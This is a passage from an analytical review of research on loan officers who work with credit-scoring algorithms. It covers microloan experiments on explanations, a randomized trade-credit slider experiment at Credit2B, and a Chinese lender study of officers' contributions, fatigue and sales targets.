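| Algorithm alone | Rich | 5.2% |
| Officers with the algorithm and its explanation | Rich | 3.1% |

Most of the improvement came from the algorithm, which reduced the default rate by 5.4 percentage points compared with officers working alone on the same information. Adding officers and explanations reduced it by a further 2.1 points, or about two-fifths of the defaults that remained under the algorithm alone.

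The 12.8% figure is a less useful comparison because it dates from before the lender introduced AI, when the applicants or the economy may have been different. The article suggests that the fall to 10.6% could be due to officers thinking more analytically when they had more data. The simpler explanation is that the extra data helped them predict repayment.

With limited information, adding the explanation lowered the default rate by 2.5 points compared with officers working alone. The article does not give the default rate for the algorithm alone on the 12 facts, so this drop does not show whether the officers contributed anything. According to the abstract, officers did not improve on the algorithm when they had explanations with limited information, or rich information without explanations. When they had both rich information and explanations, their default rate was significantly lower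 than the algorithm's alone.

A lower default rate can also result from refusing more people, and neither the abstract nor the article includes approval rates. The lender in the earlier examples gains 10 on a repaid loan and loses 60 on a default. At a default rate of 5.2%, it earns 6.36 per loan, or 3,180 on 500 loans. At 3.1%, it earns 7.83 per loan, so it needs at least 407 loans to earn as much. If officers reached the lower default rate by cutting approvals from 500 to 400, the lender would earn slightly less. But Lu and Zhang report that predictions became more accurate, which suggests that officers did more than refuse doubtful applicants.

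Lu said in the article that data are expensive and that a lender with little data should consider whether to spend its budget on a better algorithm or on more data. In some settings, Lu said, the lender may not need to motivate officers to work with the algorithm.

### Active rethinking and the gender gap

Lu and Zhang attribute the result to "active rethinking". Officers who had both rich information and an explanation connected the factors the explanation highlighted with other facts they had overlooked, and some of these connections helped them correct the algorithm's mistakes.

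In an invented example, the algorithm rejects an applicant partly because of frequent visits to a hospital. The explanation draws the officer's attention to the visits. The officer then sees in the rest of the file that the visits take place five days a week and that the applicant has a steady salary. The applicant probably works at the hospital, in which case the visits don't suggest illness or medical bills.

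This would explain why neither the additional information nor the explanation was enough on its own. An officer with the explanation but only 12 facts has little to check it against, while one with 70 facts and no explanation has no reason to look at hospital visits in particular. However, the researchers inferred the rethinking from three steps of statistical analysis, and the abstract includes no direct record of what officers were thinking. It is impossible to tell from the default rates alone whether officers reasoned this way or used the additional information differently.

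The rethinking also narrowed the gap between men and women. W. P. Carey News reports that the algorithm relied heavily on online gaming to judge creditworthiness. Because men play more than women, the algorithm's decisions alone were biased by gender, though the article does not state which sex benefited. Officers who saw the explanation tended to reduce the bias, presumably because they could see how much depended on gaming and consider other evidence.

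The gap narrowed when officers had enough information to reconsider a particular factor. This cannot be explained simply by people being fairer than algorithms, because Lu and other colleagues found elsewhere that microloan officers working without AI favoured women.

### One experiment or two

The two papers could be based on the same experiment. Lu and Zhang worked on both, under the same Chinese research grant. Both papers compare smaller and larger amounts of information, with and without explanations, and compare joint decisions with those of people and algorithms alone. If the "two stages" in Lu and Zhang's abstract are a decision before the recommendation and another after it, the procedures match as well.

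None of this settles whether the papers share data. Wang, Zhang and Lu's reference list includes Lu and Zhang's article as an ordinary entry, which would be normal either way. The same researchers have also worked on more than one lending experiment. For example, Lu, Zhang and Li (2019) had already reported a large field experiment in *The Value of Alternative Data in Credit Risk Prediction*. The abstracts do not name the lenders or give dates or sample sizes that a reader could match.

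The public evidence therefore leaves the question open. Both papers have online appendices, and Wang, Zhang and Lu's article also has replication files, so comparing these materials might resolve it. For now, counting the papers as two independent confirmations that officers can improve on an algorithm would be a mistake, because they may describe the same officers and applicants.

### Gains in four conditions or in one

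The papers appear to disagree about when officers improve on the algorithm:

| Information | Explanation | Wang, Zhang and Lu: final decisions compared with the algorithm's | Lu and Zhang: default rate compared with the algorithm's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | No | Better | Not in the abstract |
| Limited | Yes | Better, but by less than without the explanation | No improvement |
| Rich | No | Better | No improvement |
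| Rich | Yes | Better, and by more than without the explanation | Lower |

Much of the conflict could come from the researchers measuring different things. Wang, Zhang and Lu counted correct approvals and correct refusals, whereas Lu and Zhang's main result concerns the default rate, which doesn't count wrongful rejections. Suppose an algorithm approves 500 applicants and 26 default, a rate of 5.2%. Officers then approve 20 applicants whom the algorithm would have rejected, and 19 of them repay. The officers have made 18 more correct decisions than the algorithm (19 good approvals minus one default), but the default rate is still 5.2% (27 out of 520).

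This fits Lu's statement that the gains in the disagreement experiment came largely from fewer wrongful rejections, but not the fall in the default rate from 5.2% to 3.1% in Lu and Zhang's paper. To reach 3.1% only by approving more people, the officers in this example would have to add 339 borrowers to the original 500 with no further defaults. The real officers must also have refused many applicants who would have defaulted. Perhaps they did so only when they had both rich information and explanations, and Lu's statement about wrongful rejections describes an average over all four conditions. Or the two papers may analyse different lending decisions.

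Statistical precision may explain some of the remaining difference. "Could not add extra value" may mean that Lu and Zhang found no significant improvement, which would not rule out a small one. A gain too small to detect in the default rate might still be detectable when researchers count every correct and incorrect decision.

The papers agree that explanations help most when officers have rich information. Wang, Zhang and Lu even found that explanations reduced the gain when information was limited. Amin and colleagues' model of double counting may explain why. If the officer and the algorithm have the same 12 facts, the officer may count an explanation that cites the applicant's low income as new evidence and abandon a correct objection. With 70 facts, the explanation is more likely to point to something the officer has missed.

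A lender that plans to add explanations to its system should therefore first check how much other information its officers can see. If they see only the model's main inputs, these experiments give little reason to expect that explanations will help them improve on the algorithm.

### Changes in applicants and algorithms

The officers in these experiments had at least as much useful information as usual. Applications may become less informative as applicants use generative AI to help write them. In *From Signal to Noise*, another paper under review, Lu, Paramveer Dhillon and colleagues had 59 professional loan officers assess 1,000 microloan applications and varied the share of applicants who used a language model from 0% to 75%.

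When 15% to 30% of applicants used a language model, officers approved more qualified borrowers and the default rate did not change. When 60% to 75% did, the applications became so similar in style that officers could learn less from them. Officers then put in less effort and approved loans more cautiously, and the loans they granted performed worse overall. Where officers get some of their soft information from applicants' own writing, widespread use of language models could thus weaken their grounds for overriding an algorithm.

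Algorithms also change as they learn from new data and from their users. *Augmented Algorithms, Adaptive Humans?*, a working paper by Lu, Lu, Huang and Wang, examines how such a change affected whether food-delivery riders followed an AI's advice. The study is a natural experiment, since the change happened in the course of business and the researchers didn't arrange it. When the AI's advice became more human-like, experienced riders followed it more often. They made more deliveries per hour, but at first a smaller share arrived on time. Their punctuality later recovered as they learned to work with the new advice. Less experienced riders who consistently followed the AI also performed better.

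Riders receive feedback within the hour, while a loan officer may wait months to learn whether a borrower repays. Officers would therefore probably take much longer to adjust to a new algorithm, so a lender that compared their results before and after an update could mistake a temporary decline for a lasting one.

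## Trade creditors allowed to adjust the algorithm's credit limit

The microloan officers mostly decided whether to lend at all, while a supplier that lets business customers pay later usually has to decide how much each may owe. *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019) reports a field experiment with 428 such suppliers and close to 500,000 of their customers. An algorithm recommended credit limits to all the suppliers, and a random half could adjust those limits on screen.

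### How Credit2B recommends a limit

A bakery that receives flour in March and pays for it in May has in effect borrowed from the mill, an arrangement called trade credit. The suppliers in the experiment made their profit on the goods and charged no interest on the credit. They also set no special conditions, so their main choice was how much credit to give. A supplier may know things about a customer that a bank does not, because they deal with each other often and the supplier may visit the premises or hear how much the customer plans to order.

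All the suppliers belonged to Credit2B, an information network that the payments-software company Billtrust bought in 2018. Every month, each member uploads what its customers owe and how late their payments are. Credit2B combines these records with credit-bureau data, financial filings and other sources. A neural network then predicts whether a customer will pay late or on time. Credit2B converts the prediction into a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer customers.

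To set a credit limit, Credit2B first estimates the most a supplier should let the customer owe if the score were a perfect 100, given the size of their trade. It then lowers this ceiling according to the actual score. If the reduction were proportional, a customer with a ceiling of $50,000 and a score of 70 would get a limit of $35,000. Two suppliers that share a customer see the same score but can receive different limits.

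Billtrust's *Applying machine learning to leverage big data for commercial credit scoring* reports that, in a test on 40,000 companies, the neural network was 30% more accurate than the traditional models many credit departments use. It also notes that such models fall short after wars, natural disasters and political upheavals, when past patterns no longer hold. Members seemed fairly content with the system before the experiment, rating the scores 7.2 out of 10 on average in a survey, though only 14% replied. One praised the scores for well-established companies but said that "for certain companies they fall short".

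### The slider

The new feature was a slider, a horizontal line with "Conservative" at one end and "Aggressive" at the other. A marker in the middle showed the algorithm's limit, and the user could drag it either way. Credit2B released the slider on November 30, 2018 to suppliers the researchers had picked at random, and the others saw no change. An email, a webinar and a banner on the home page encouraged users to adjust limits when they had private information about a customer. Neither group knew it was part of an experiment.

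Suppliers without the slider could also depart from the recommended limit, but company rules often made this harder. Many companies required a Credit2B report in the file before they approved a sale on credit. Some made their staff follow the limit strictly, and others required a senior manager to approve exceptions. When a user moved the slider, the limit in the report changed too, so the paperwork matched the decision. The experiment therefore compares more discretion with less, and doesn't measure what would happen if suppliers followed every recommendation.

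Credit2B did not save the slider's positions, so Costello and colleagues had to infer its use from what customers owed. They calculated the percentage gap between each customer's debt and the recommended limit, ignoring the direction. If the recommended limit is $100,000, a customer who owes $150,000 and one who owes $50,000 both have a deviation of 50%. The measure assumes that customers borrow up to their limit because the credit is free. That will be wrong for a customer who bought less that month, but such cases should be about equally common in both groups.

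### Comparing the changes in two groups

The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. They measured how much the average deviation changed in each group after the slider appeared, then subtracted the change in the group without the slider from the change in the group with it. Before the experiment, the average was about 51% in both groups. Suppose it then rose to 53% among suppliers without the slider and to 71% among those with it. The 2-point rise in the first group would reflect whatever else happened that winter, such as seasonal sales. Subtracting it from the 20-point rise in the second group would leave 18 points as the effect of the slider.

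Written as a regression, the calculation is

deviation = β₁ × After + β₂ × (Slider × After) + fixed effects + error

where After is 1 from December 2018 onwards and Slider is 1 for suppliers that received the feature. The coefficient β₂ is the effect of interest. The fixed effects remove stable differences between suppliers, between customers and between particular pairs of the two. In the strictest version they also remove anything that happens to a customer in a given month, so that the comparison is between suppliers with and without the slider dealing with the same customer at the same time.

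The estimate of β₂ was 0.183, with a standard error (a measure of sampling uncertainty) of 0.038. Costello and colleagues call this an 18% larger increase, but the difference is 18 percentage points, more than a third of the starting level. The strictest version gives 13 points. In the first month, 99% of the suppliers with the slider increased their average deviation by more than 20%. That is remarkable uptake for an optional feature that users had heard about only the day before its release, and without a record of the slider's positions, it can't be checked directly.

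Increases in credit were much larger than cuts. Where customers owed less than the recommended limit, the slider widened the gap by about 8 points, an estimate barely distinguishable from zero. Where they owed more, it widened the gap by about 49 points. A supplier can't cut credit by more than 100% but can raise it by any amount, which would produce some asymmetry by itself. The researchers got similar results after adding a rough measure of outright refusals.

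They found no change in the total amount of credit and concluded that suppliers had made many small cuts to offset a few large increases. The estimate for total credit is too imprecise to settle this, since its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 30% to a rise of about 32%. Suppliers with the slider did move some credit to customers with lower scores from those with scores above 80, who had received more than half of it before the experiment.

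### Payment and credit scores afterwards

To test whether the adjustments were wise, Costello and colleagues held each customer's share of a supplier's credit at its December 2018 level and followed the same customers through January and February. For example, two customers might each have 20% of their debt overdue in December. By January, the first has 10% overdue and the second has 30%. A supplier that had divided its credit equally between them still has 20% overdue. For a supplier that had given 70% of its credit to the first customer, the figure falls to 16%, because it favoured the customer whose payments were about to improve.

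The main outcome was the share of current debt that became overdue by up to 30 days in the following month. The researchers call this default, but a bill paid three weeks late costs a supplier far less than one never paid. The share fell by 13 percentage points more among suppliers with the slider (coefficient −0.130, standard error 0.040). The probability that a debt went to a collection agency, a much more serious outcome, fell by 0.6 percentage points more.

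The customers' credit scores also improved, with the average Credit2B score, weighted by how much they owed, rising by 2.5 points more than in the other group. The suppliers' lending could affect this score, so the researchers preferred one from the credit bureau Experian, which did not use data on that lending. The Experian score, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose by 2.8 points more than in the other group.

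Some of this improvement might have occurred even if suppliers had no foresight. Customers with unusually low scores tend to recover somewhat because part of a low score is temporary bad luck. Suppliers with the slider had just moved credit towards lower-scoring customers, so their portfolios had more room to improve from December onwards. Comparing customers with the same starting score would show how much of the improvement this recovery explains. It cannot explain everything, because the slider also increased deviations for customers that many suppliers competed for, and those customers' payments got worse.

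### Which customers the adjustments suited

The benefit came mainly from private firms, which do not publish financial statements, and among private firms, mainly from those with no account on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. The table shows the slider's effect for several groups, with standard errors in brackets. Chance is an unlikely explanation for an estimate only if the estimate is at least about twice its standard error.

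| Customers | Deviation from the recommended limit | Share of debt becoming overdue | Experian score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private, no social media | +0.194 (0.043) | −0.178 (0.051) | +3.9 (1.1) |
| Private, with social media | +0.073 (0.051) | −0.045 (0.050) | +1.0 (0.9) |
| Public | +0.209 (0.134) | −0.013 (0.038) | +0.4 (0.5) |
| Fewer competing suppliers | +0.120 (0.119) | −0.051 (0.115) | +0.5 (1.1) |
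| More competing suppliers | +0.167 (0.093) | +0.249 (0.149) | −0.8 (0.8) |

For public firms and for private firms with social media accounts, the slider made no detectable difference to payment or Experian scores. Costello and colleagues suggest that the algorithm already makes good use of newer kinds of data about these firms, leaving staff little to add. If so, private firms are no longer always hard for an algorithm to assess. But firms with social media accounts may also be larger or older, or leave more records of other kinds, and the experiment does not show which of these matters. Costello knew the model's inputs but had signed a nondisclosure agreement.

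The result for private firms without social media fits the idea that an override needs to rest on a fact missing from the score. Suppliers' notes on their customers contain such facts. One reads, "Heard rumor that they lost their largest customer." Another says a customer was short of cash but grateful for generous terms and promised to pay eventually. Suppliers had written at least one note in the past year on 17.9% of the customers with large deviations, compared with 6.2% of those with small ones. This suggests staff knew more about the customers whose limits they changed, although they may also write more notes about any customer who needs a special decision.

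The researchers did not register their choice of groups in advance, which makes it easier to find a difference by chance. As a check, they used a machine-learning method to search for the groups in which the slider had changed lending most. It identified private firms with at most one social media account and at least four suppliers. This supports their account of where suppliers used the slider, but it does not test where the slider improved payment.

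### Credit as a way to win orders

Costello and colleagues treat customers with an above-average number of suppliers as the ones suppliers compete for, since they can take their business elsewhere. Among these customers, the slider seems to have increased credit risk. The share of debt becoming overdue rose by 25 points relative to the other group, though the estimate is less than twice its standard error. The probability of collection rose by 0.2 points, and the Credit2B score fell by 1.2. The Experian score also fell, but that could easily be due to chance.

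Suppliers with the slider also received more orders, with a coefficient of 0.679 on the logarithm of order volume. The researchers describe this as a 68% larger increase, but a log difference of that size corresponds to about 97%. They interpret the result as suppliers knowingly accepting more risk from contested customers in return for sales, a goal the algorithm was not trained to pursue.

Such a decision can be sensible even when the algorithm is right about the risk. Suppose a supplier charges 100 for goods that cost it 70. It gains 30 if the customer pays and loses 70 if not, so it should sell on credit when the probability of default is below 30/100, or 30%. The supplier would lose an average of 5 on a customer with a 35% probability of default. If a customer who pays will also place later orders worth another 20 in profit, the gain rises to 50 and the threshold to 50/120, or 41.7%.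 The supplier can then expect to earn 8 from the same customer.

If a supplier judges staff on repayment alone, those who approve ten customers like this will look bad, because three or four of the customers will default. The supplier should instead count the additional profit. It should also ask whether the customer would have bought the same goods within the recommended limit, since in that case the extra credit adds risk without increasing sales.

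The evidence that suppliers made this trade is thin. The order data cover only each supplier as a whole, so the researchers could not check whether the new orders came from contested customers. The figures come largely from customers' own projections, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 4% to 274%. It is also odd that orders would nearly double with no detectable growth in total credit. The users typically worked in risk management, not sales, and Costello and colleagues could not observe their incentives.

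The results for contested customers are also hard to reconcile with the overall results. Customers with more suppliers and those with fewer make up nearly the whole sample, so the overall effect should normally lie between the effects for the two groups. Yet overdue debt fell by 13 points overall, while it fell by 5 points in one group and rose by 25 in the other. Both credit scores show the same inconsistency. Large sampling errors may explain this, in which case the harm among contested customers is also very uncertain. The abstract of the journal version, *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020), mentions stronger effects in competitive markets but not worse payment there.

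A bank experiment gives better evidence that sales goals can increase risk. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Loan Prospecting and the Loss of Soft Information*, studied a large US commercial bank that had some loan officers look for new borrowers. Loans became larger and more numerous, and defaults increased. A lender may accept more risk to gain business, but an officer under pressure to bring in loans may take more risk than the lender wants.

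### Did the slider give permission or a reminder?

Sutherland (2020), in *Technology is changing lending*, questions whether the slider gave suppliers much new discretion. Before the experiment, credit lines already deviated from the recommendation by more than 50% on average, and most differed from it materially. The slider and its accompanying messages may mainly have reminded staff of a freedom they already had. This would be a salience effect, in which people act on what has just come to their attention.

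The pattern of adjustments is Sutherland's main evidence. The slider raised deviations by 23 points for newer customers and 9 points for older ones, but staff should have made the largest changes for long-standing customers if they were using soft information built up over years. The estimate was also larger for public firms than for private ones, although staff should have less to add about public firms. Sutherland argues that staff already used their judgement for familiar private customers without prompting, whereas a reminder could lead them to reconsider new customers and public firms.

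The evidence on public firms is weak. The estimate for them is based on only 1,661 observations, compared with more than 1.4 million for private firms, and is consistent with anything from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 47. Costello and colleagues found no significant difference between public and private firms.

The evidence for a difference between newer and older customers is stronger. The researchers attribute it to suppliers investigating new customers closely at the start, when the algorithm has few transactions to learn from. Suppliers told them this, and it makes sense that human knowledge would help most where the algorithm has the least data. However, the usual theory of relationship lending is that a lender learns about a borrower over many dealings. Also, if knowledge of new customers drove the results, payment should have improved most among them, but overdue debt fell slightly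 more for older customers (15 points against 12).

Costello and colleagues also found similar results when they repeated their analysis with only the suppliers whose average deviation had been below 10%. These suppliers had used little discretion before, so the slider may have loosened a restriction for them, but they may just as easily have been the suppliers who most needed a reminder.

Salience can explain why staff made more adjustments but not why payment improved afterwards. If the reminder had only prompted arbitrary adjustments, those adjustments should not have predicted which customers would pay. Most plausibly, many staff had useful knowledge and the slider prompted them to apply it, either by making adjustments easier to document or by reminding staff that they could make them. The experiment can't separate these two effects because the same suppliers received the tool, the instructions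 and the publicity. A third group that received only an email about its existing freedom to depart from the limit would have helped separate them. If the email had worked as well as the slider, a lender could get the benefit without changing its software.

### A short test of a 2018 system

The researchers followed payments for only two months after December 2018. Because trade credit is short-term, that was long enough to detect late payments, but it was too short to show whether contested customers stayed loyal or eventually failed to pay. Staff may also have used the slider more carefully while it was new. Closer monitoring of some customers could also have improved payment. The researchers asked a selection of suppliers about this, and the seven that replied reported no changes in staffing or incentives, but so few replies are weak evidence.

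Costello sat on Credit2B's advisory board, as the paper discloses, and presented the slider to the company's clients before its release. Credit2B had a commercial interest in clients liking the feature. But the researchers assigned the suppliers at random themselves, and they report harm among contested customers as well as benefits. Still, a replication on another platform by people without such ties would make the findings more convincing.

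The results may also carry over poorly to ordinary loans. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) point out that trade credit is tied to a sale, lasts a short time and has no explicit interest rate. A bank officer who approves a risky loan usually has no profit on goods to offset the risk.

The technology has also changed since 2017, the date of the neural network, which showed users its limit as a single number. PYMNTS's *Billtrust Debuts Agentic Credit to Catch Payment Risks* reports that in March 2026 Billtrust launched a new system for recommending credit limits, which uses data on 13 million buyers and 25 years of payments. Billtrust says the system gives reasons for each recommendation and ranks accounts by urgency, while staff keep the final decision. With better data, there may be fewer customers about whom staff have information the algorithm lacks, but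 the reasons could make it easier for staff to see when they do have such information.

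## Loan officers with the final say at a Chinese small-business lender

Costello and colleagues chose at random which suppliers received the slider. Chen and colleagues instead did an observational study, using the ordinary records of a Chinese small-business lender where loan officers see an algorithm's recommendation and make the final decision. Every officer saw the recommendations, so no group worked without the algorithm, and nobody arranged for some officers to be tired or behind on their targets.

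The researchers wrote a draft in December 2025 and presented a revised analysis in May 2026. The revisions included a different assumption about interest rates, and together they changed the officers' average contribution from a small loss to a small gain.

### From officers to an algorithm and back

The company opened in Zhejiang province in December 2015. Officers made all its decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an algorithm alone made them from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then hired new officers and gave them the final say.

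The main reason was a legal cap on interest rates, which limits how much default risk the lender can afford to take. Ignoring its own costs, a lender whose defaulting borrowers repay nothing on a one-year loan breaks even at 24% interest if 19.4% of borrowers default (24/124), and at 12% interest if 10.7% default (12/112). Once the algorithm could no longer raise rates far enough, it rejected so many applicants that the company struggled to grow. The company brought officers back partly to approve more loans, so frequent overrides may reflect company policy as well as the officers' own judgement.

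Chinese regulators have capped the total annual cost of loans from micro loan companies at 24% and want to lower it to about 12% by the end of 2027, according to Caixin Global's *China caps borrowing costs charged by micro loan companies* (2026). The officers in this study charged an average rate of 14.51%.

A customer officer, who also looks for new borrowers, helps applicants with the paperwork. The algorithm then analyses more than 20,000 variables, including central bank credit records and the applicant's spending. It recommends approval or rejection and proposes an amount, an interest rate and a term, even for applicants it would reject. Next, a loan officer meets the applicant and the customer officer online for about 30 minutes, makes the decision and writes down the reasons for it. These reasons give researchers a direct record of soft information, which Liu had to infer from the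 part of each decision that the data could not explain.

Chen and colleagues studied 18,490 loans that officers approved in 2024. On average, the officers lent more than the algorithm recommended (161,846 yuan against 126,947), charged lower interest rates (14.51% against 18.15%) and gave borrowers longer to repay (24.6 months against 16.6). The algorithm had recommended rejecting 60.9% of these loans.

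### Estimating profit under the algorithm's terms

The actual profit on a loan is the present value of everything the borrower pays, plus anything the company recovers after a default, minus the amount lent. To find what the officer contributed, Chen and colleagues also had to estimate the profit under the algorithm's terms, which no borrower received. The loans are credit lines that borrowers draw on as needed, so the estimate depends on how much a borrower would have drawn under a different limit.

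In the researchers' example, the algorithm recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%. The officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%, and the borrower drew 100,000, or half the limit. Chen and colleagues assume that the borrower would also have drawn half of the algorithm's limit and repaid it on the same schedule. The real loan earned 5,933 yuan, and the hypothetical loan of 50,000 would have earned 3,491. The officer's contribution is the difference as a share of the amount borrowed:

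(5,933 − 3,491) / 100,000 = 2.44%

But the algorithm's limit would have covered the whole 100,000. If the borrower had drawn all of it at the algorithm's higher rate, the hypothetical profit would double to 6,982 yuan, and the officer's contribution would be −1.05%. Whether the officer's decision looks good or bad therefore depends on how much the borrower is assumed to draw.

### The average contribution

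In their December draft, Chen and colleagues calculated the hypothetical profit for applicants the algorithm would reject using the interest rate the algorithm proposed. These rates were often very high, and it is unclear whether anyone would have accepted them. In the main analysis in their May slides, they instead used the average rate on the previous month's loans, reasoning that the company could have lent the money to somebody else.

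| | December 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit per loan, officers' decisions | 13,153 yuan | 13,153 yuan |
| Average profit per loan, algorithm's terms (estimate) | 13,377 yuan | 12,109 yuan |
| Officers' average contribution | −0.50% | +0.21% |
| Loans with a positive contribution | 52% | 57% |
| Standard deviation of the contribution | 6.8 points | 6.2 points |

The two versions differ only in their estimate of the algorithm's profit. Both give each applicant the algorithm rejected a hypothetical loan that goes bad whenever the real one did. If the company had followed the algorithm, it would have lent these applicants nothing and had the money available for other borrowers, with their own risk of default. The comparison is therefore not with a true algorithm-only benchmark for three in five loans, and the study does not settle whether the officers added value on average.

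The contribution varied widely from loan to loan. In the May analysis, it was below −1.8% for a quarter of loans and above 3.6% for another quarter. In the December draft, after the researchers limited extreme values, it ranged from −27% to 11%. Larger loans produce this lopsided pattern because the lender earns a little extra interest if the borrower repays but can lose most of the extra principal if the borrower defaults. Differences in loan amount accounted for 89% of the variation that the researchers' model of loan terms could explain.

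### Factors that raised or lowered the contribution

Chen and colleagues then compared loans with and without particular features, adjusting for the month, the borrower's industry and the individual officer. The table gives the May estimates in percentage points of the amount borrowed, so an effect of +0.46 equals 460 yuan on a 100,000-yuan loan.

| Presumed cause | What the researchers measured | Effect |
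|---|---|---|
| Soft information | Written reasons among the longest quarter | +0.37 |
| | Reasons mention business prospects | +0.22 |
| | Reasons mention family support | +0.46 |
| | Reasons explain a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.44 |
| | Referral by an existing client or acquaintance | +0.22 |
| Personal ties and targets | Officer and borrower from the same province | −1.00 |
| | Customer officer works in a remote area | −0.60 |
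| | Officer behind on approvals that day | −0.70 |
| Algorithm aversion | Borrower has unpaid loans elsewhere | −1.47 |
| | Officer requests data the algorithm already used | −0.48 |
| Fatigue | Busiest hours for approvals | −0.23 |
| | Working hours around national holidays | −0.39 |

Each effect is unlikely to be due to chance when tested on its own, but each model explains only 1% to 2.4% of the variation in the officers' contribution, even with the adjustments for month, industry and officer.

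The officers' written reasons contain facts that can justify an override. One officer wrote, "The client has a legal case pending, but he is the plaintiff." Another explained that a borrower's debts had risen because of a home renovation that was now complete. A third noted that a borrower's son was willing to help pay the interest. In the December draft, explanations of lawsuits added 1.07 points when the algorithm had recommended rejection and only 0.16 when it had recommended approval. One would expect this difference if such explanations help officers recognise the algorithm's wrongful rejections.

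However, officers write these reasons to justify a decision, so a long comment could also mean that the officer was careful or that the decision was easy to defend. Adjusting for individual officers removes differences in their usual style, but not differences in how carefully the same officer treats different applicants.

### Personal ties and sales targets

A shared home province, which applied to 5% of loans, is a crude measure of a personal tie, since an officer may never have met the borrower. Officers might know more about businesses from their own region, but any such advantage was too small to prevent a lower contribution. *Does FinTech reduce human biases?*, by Chen, Dong and colleagues, found a similar gap between local and nonlocal borrowers in loan size relative to collateral. The gap shrank substantially when loan officers started from algorithmic lending decisions, but advisory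 credit scores alone had no detectable effect.

The company also expects loan officers to judge the quality of the customer officers who bring in applicants, which is harder when those colleagues work far away. In the December draft, the researchers had looked for favouritism differently, by identifying loans on which the loan officer charged no more than the customer officer had suggested. The contribution on these loans was 0.93 points lower. But a low interest rate reduces the profit on a repaid loan whether or not the two employees know each other, so this was weak evidence of a personal connection.

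Sales targets create a more direct conflict of interest. Officers who approve more loans are likely to receive a larger bonus, and a large screen in their meeting room shows everyone's progress in real time. The researchers counted officers as behind if their approvals so far that day were below the average for all officers over the same hours in the previous week. Officers made 55% of their approvals while behind. They may have approved weaker loans to catch up, or fallen behind because that day's applications were difficult.

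The US bank experiment by Agarwal and Ben-David provides stronger evidence that targets cause harm. When the bank rewarded officers for loan volume, the default rate rose by 24%, although the approved borrowers looked no riskier in the recorded data. The officers had overlooked unfavourable soft information, the kind of information the Chinese company needs its officers to provide.

### Algorithm aversion or ordinary caution

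Algorithm aversion is a reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it would improve the decision. The May slides illustrate it with the remark that, after more than ten years' experience, "we have better judgement than the model." The researchers measured it partly by whether officers asked for hard information that the algorithm had already processed. Such requests are a reasonable sign of distrust, although an officer may also ask to check a suspicious figure. The effect fell to −0.20 and was no longer distinguishable from zero when the researchers included all twelve factors together.

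Their other measure, whether the borrower had unpaid loans elsewhere, describes the borrower rather than the officer's attitude. The researchers reason that an algorithm is better at assessing several debts at once, so an officer who departs from its advice in these cases is likely to make the decision worse. In the December draft, they instead took unpaid loans as a sign of a complex application that strained the officer's attention. The measure has the largest effect in the study, but that effect cannot establish whether either explanation is right.

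### Tired officers

The company's officers start at 8 a.m. and approve the most loans between 10 and 11 a.m. and between 4 and 5 p.m. Their contribution was slightly lower during these hours. Haste could explain the drop in both periods. Fatigue is a plausible explanation for the late afternoon but less so for the morning, when officers have been at work for only two or three hours.

*Making sense of soft information* (Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman, 2018) found a similar pattern at a credit union. Using soft information led to worse loans there when loan officers were busy, just before a weekend, or around a national holiday. Extra information about a borrower may therefore be little help to an officer who has no time to interpret it.

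Fatigue can also lead to wrongful rejections. Baer and Schnall (2021), in *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue*, studied 26,501 decisions by 30 credit officers at a large bank on whether to ease the payment terms of business loans. An algorithm had already dealt with the straightforward requests. The officers handled about 46 of the remaining requests a day and rejected most of them. They approved fewer between 11 a.m. and 3 p.m. than earlier in the morning, and fewer again after 5 p.m. For a typical request, the chance of approval fell by up to 4 percentage points from about 36%.

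Baer and Schnall estimated that the bank would have collected another $509,023 on that month's requests if officers had always decided as they did before 11 a.m. This assumes that approval itself made borrowers more likely to repay, which the researchers could only estimate by comparing approved and rejected requests with similar recorded risks. At the Chinese lender, a wrongful rejection by a tired officer would not appear in the data, because Chen and colleagues studied only approved loans.

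### The new evaluation policy of July 2024

At first, the company had no formal policy for evaluating its new officers. From July 1, 2024, it gave equal weight to the number of loans an officer approved and the default rate on the officer's approvals over the previous 12 months. Chen and colleagues compared the effects of the twelve factors in the two halves of the year.

Soft information became more useful. The effect of family support rose from +0.20 to +0.79, and that of business prospects rose from almost nothing to +0.47. Personal ties did less harm, and the effect of a shared province shrank from −1.57 to −0.31. Officers who know that a default will count against them have more reason to check a relative's promise of help and less reason to do a favour for a borrower from their own province.

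Other problems got worse. The effect of being behind on approvals went from −0.60 to −0.94, perhaps because the number of approvals still made up half of the evaluation. The effect of the busiest hours went from zero to −0.60, and the effect of unpaid loans elsewhere went from −1.32 to −1.72. The researchers suggest that considering quality as well as quantity made the work more demanding. If so, a lender that starts judging its officers on defaults may also need to give them fewer applications.

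The company introduced the policy for everyone at once, so there is no comparison group. By July, the officers had more experience with the algorithm, and business conditions may have changed. The researchers also excluded about 6,800 loans that were still running when they collected the data. More of these loans probably came from the second half of the year, so the later sample probably contains too many loans that ended quickly. The changes in individual effects also don't show whether the officers' average contribution rose.

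### Liu's objections and the researchers' checks

In a discussion of the paper, Miao Liu, who studied officers' use of hard and soft information at another Chinese lender, welcomed the use of written reasons but raised serious doubts about the measure of profit. Liu emphasised that the algorithm's results are constructed, and was most troubled by the assumption that a borrower would have been equally likely to default under the algorithm's terms and the officer's.

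Suppose the algorithm recommends 50,000 yuan and the officer lends 100,000. The borrower could have repaid the smaller loan but defaults on the larger one, and the company loses 40,000. The method assumes the borrower would have defaulted on the smaller loan too, losing the company about 20,000, so it calculates the officer's contribution as −20%. If the smaller loan would have earned 4,000, the true figure is −44%. The method therefore misses much of the harm when a larger loan causes a default. It can also miss a benefit, such as when an officer prevents a default by setting a longer term with lower monthly payments.

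The May slides contain four checks that address these objections. The researchers restored the algorithm's interest rates for rejected applicants. They limited the analysis to loans that did not default, where the assumption of equal risk is more plausible. They assumed that borrowers would have drawn the amount they actually drew, up to the algorithm's limit. Finally, they used actual profit as the outcome and included the estimated profit under the algorithm's terms only as a control.

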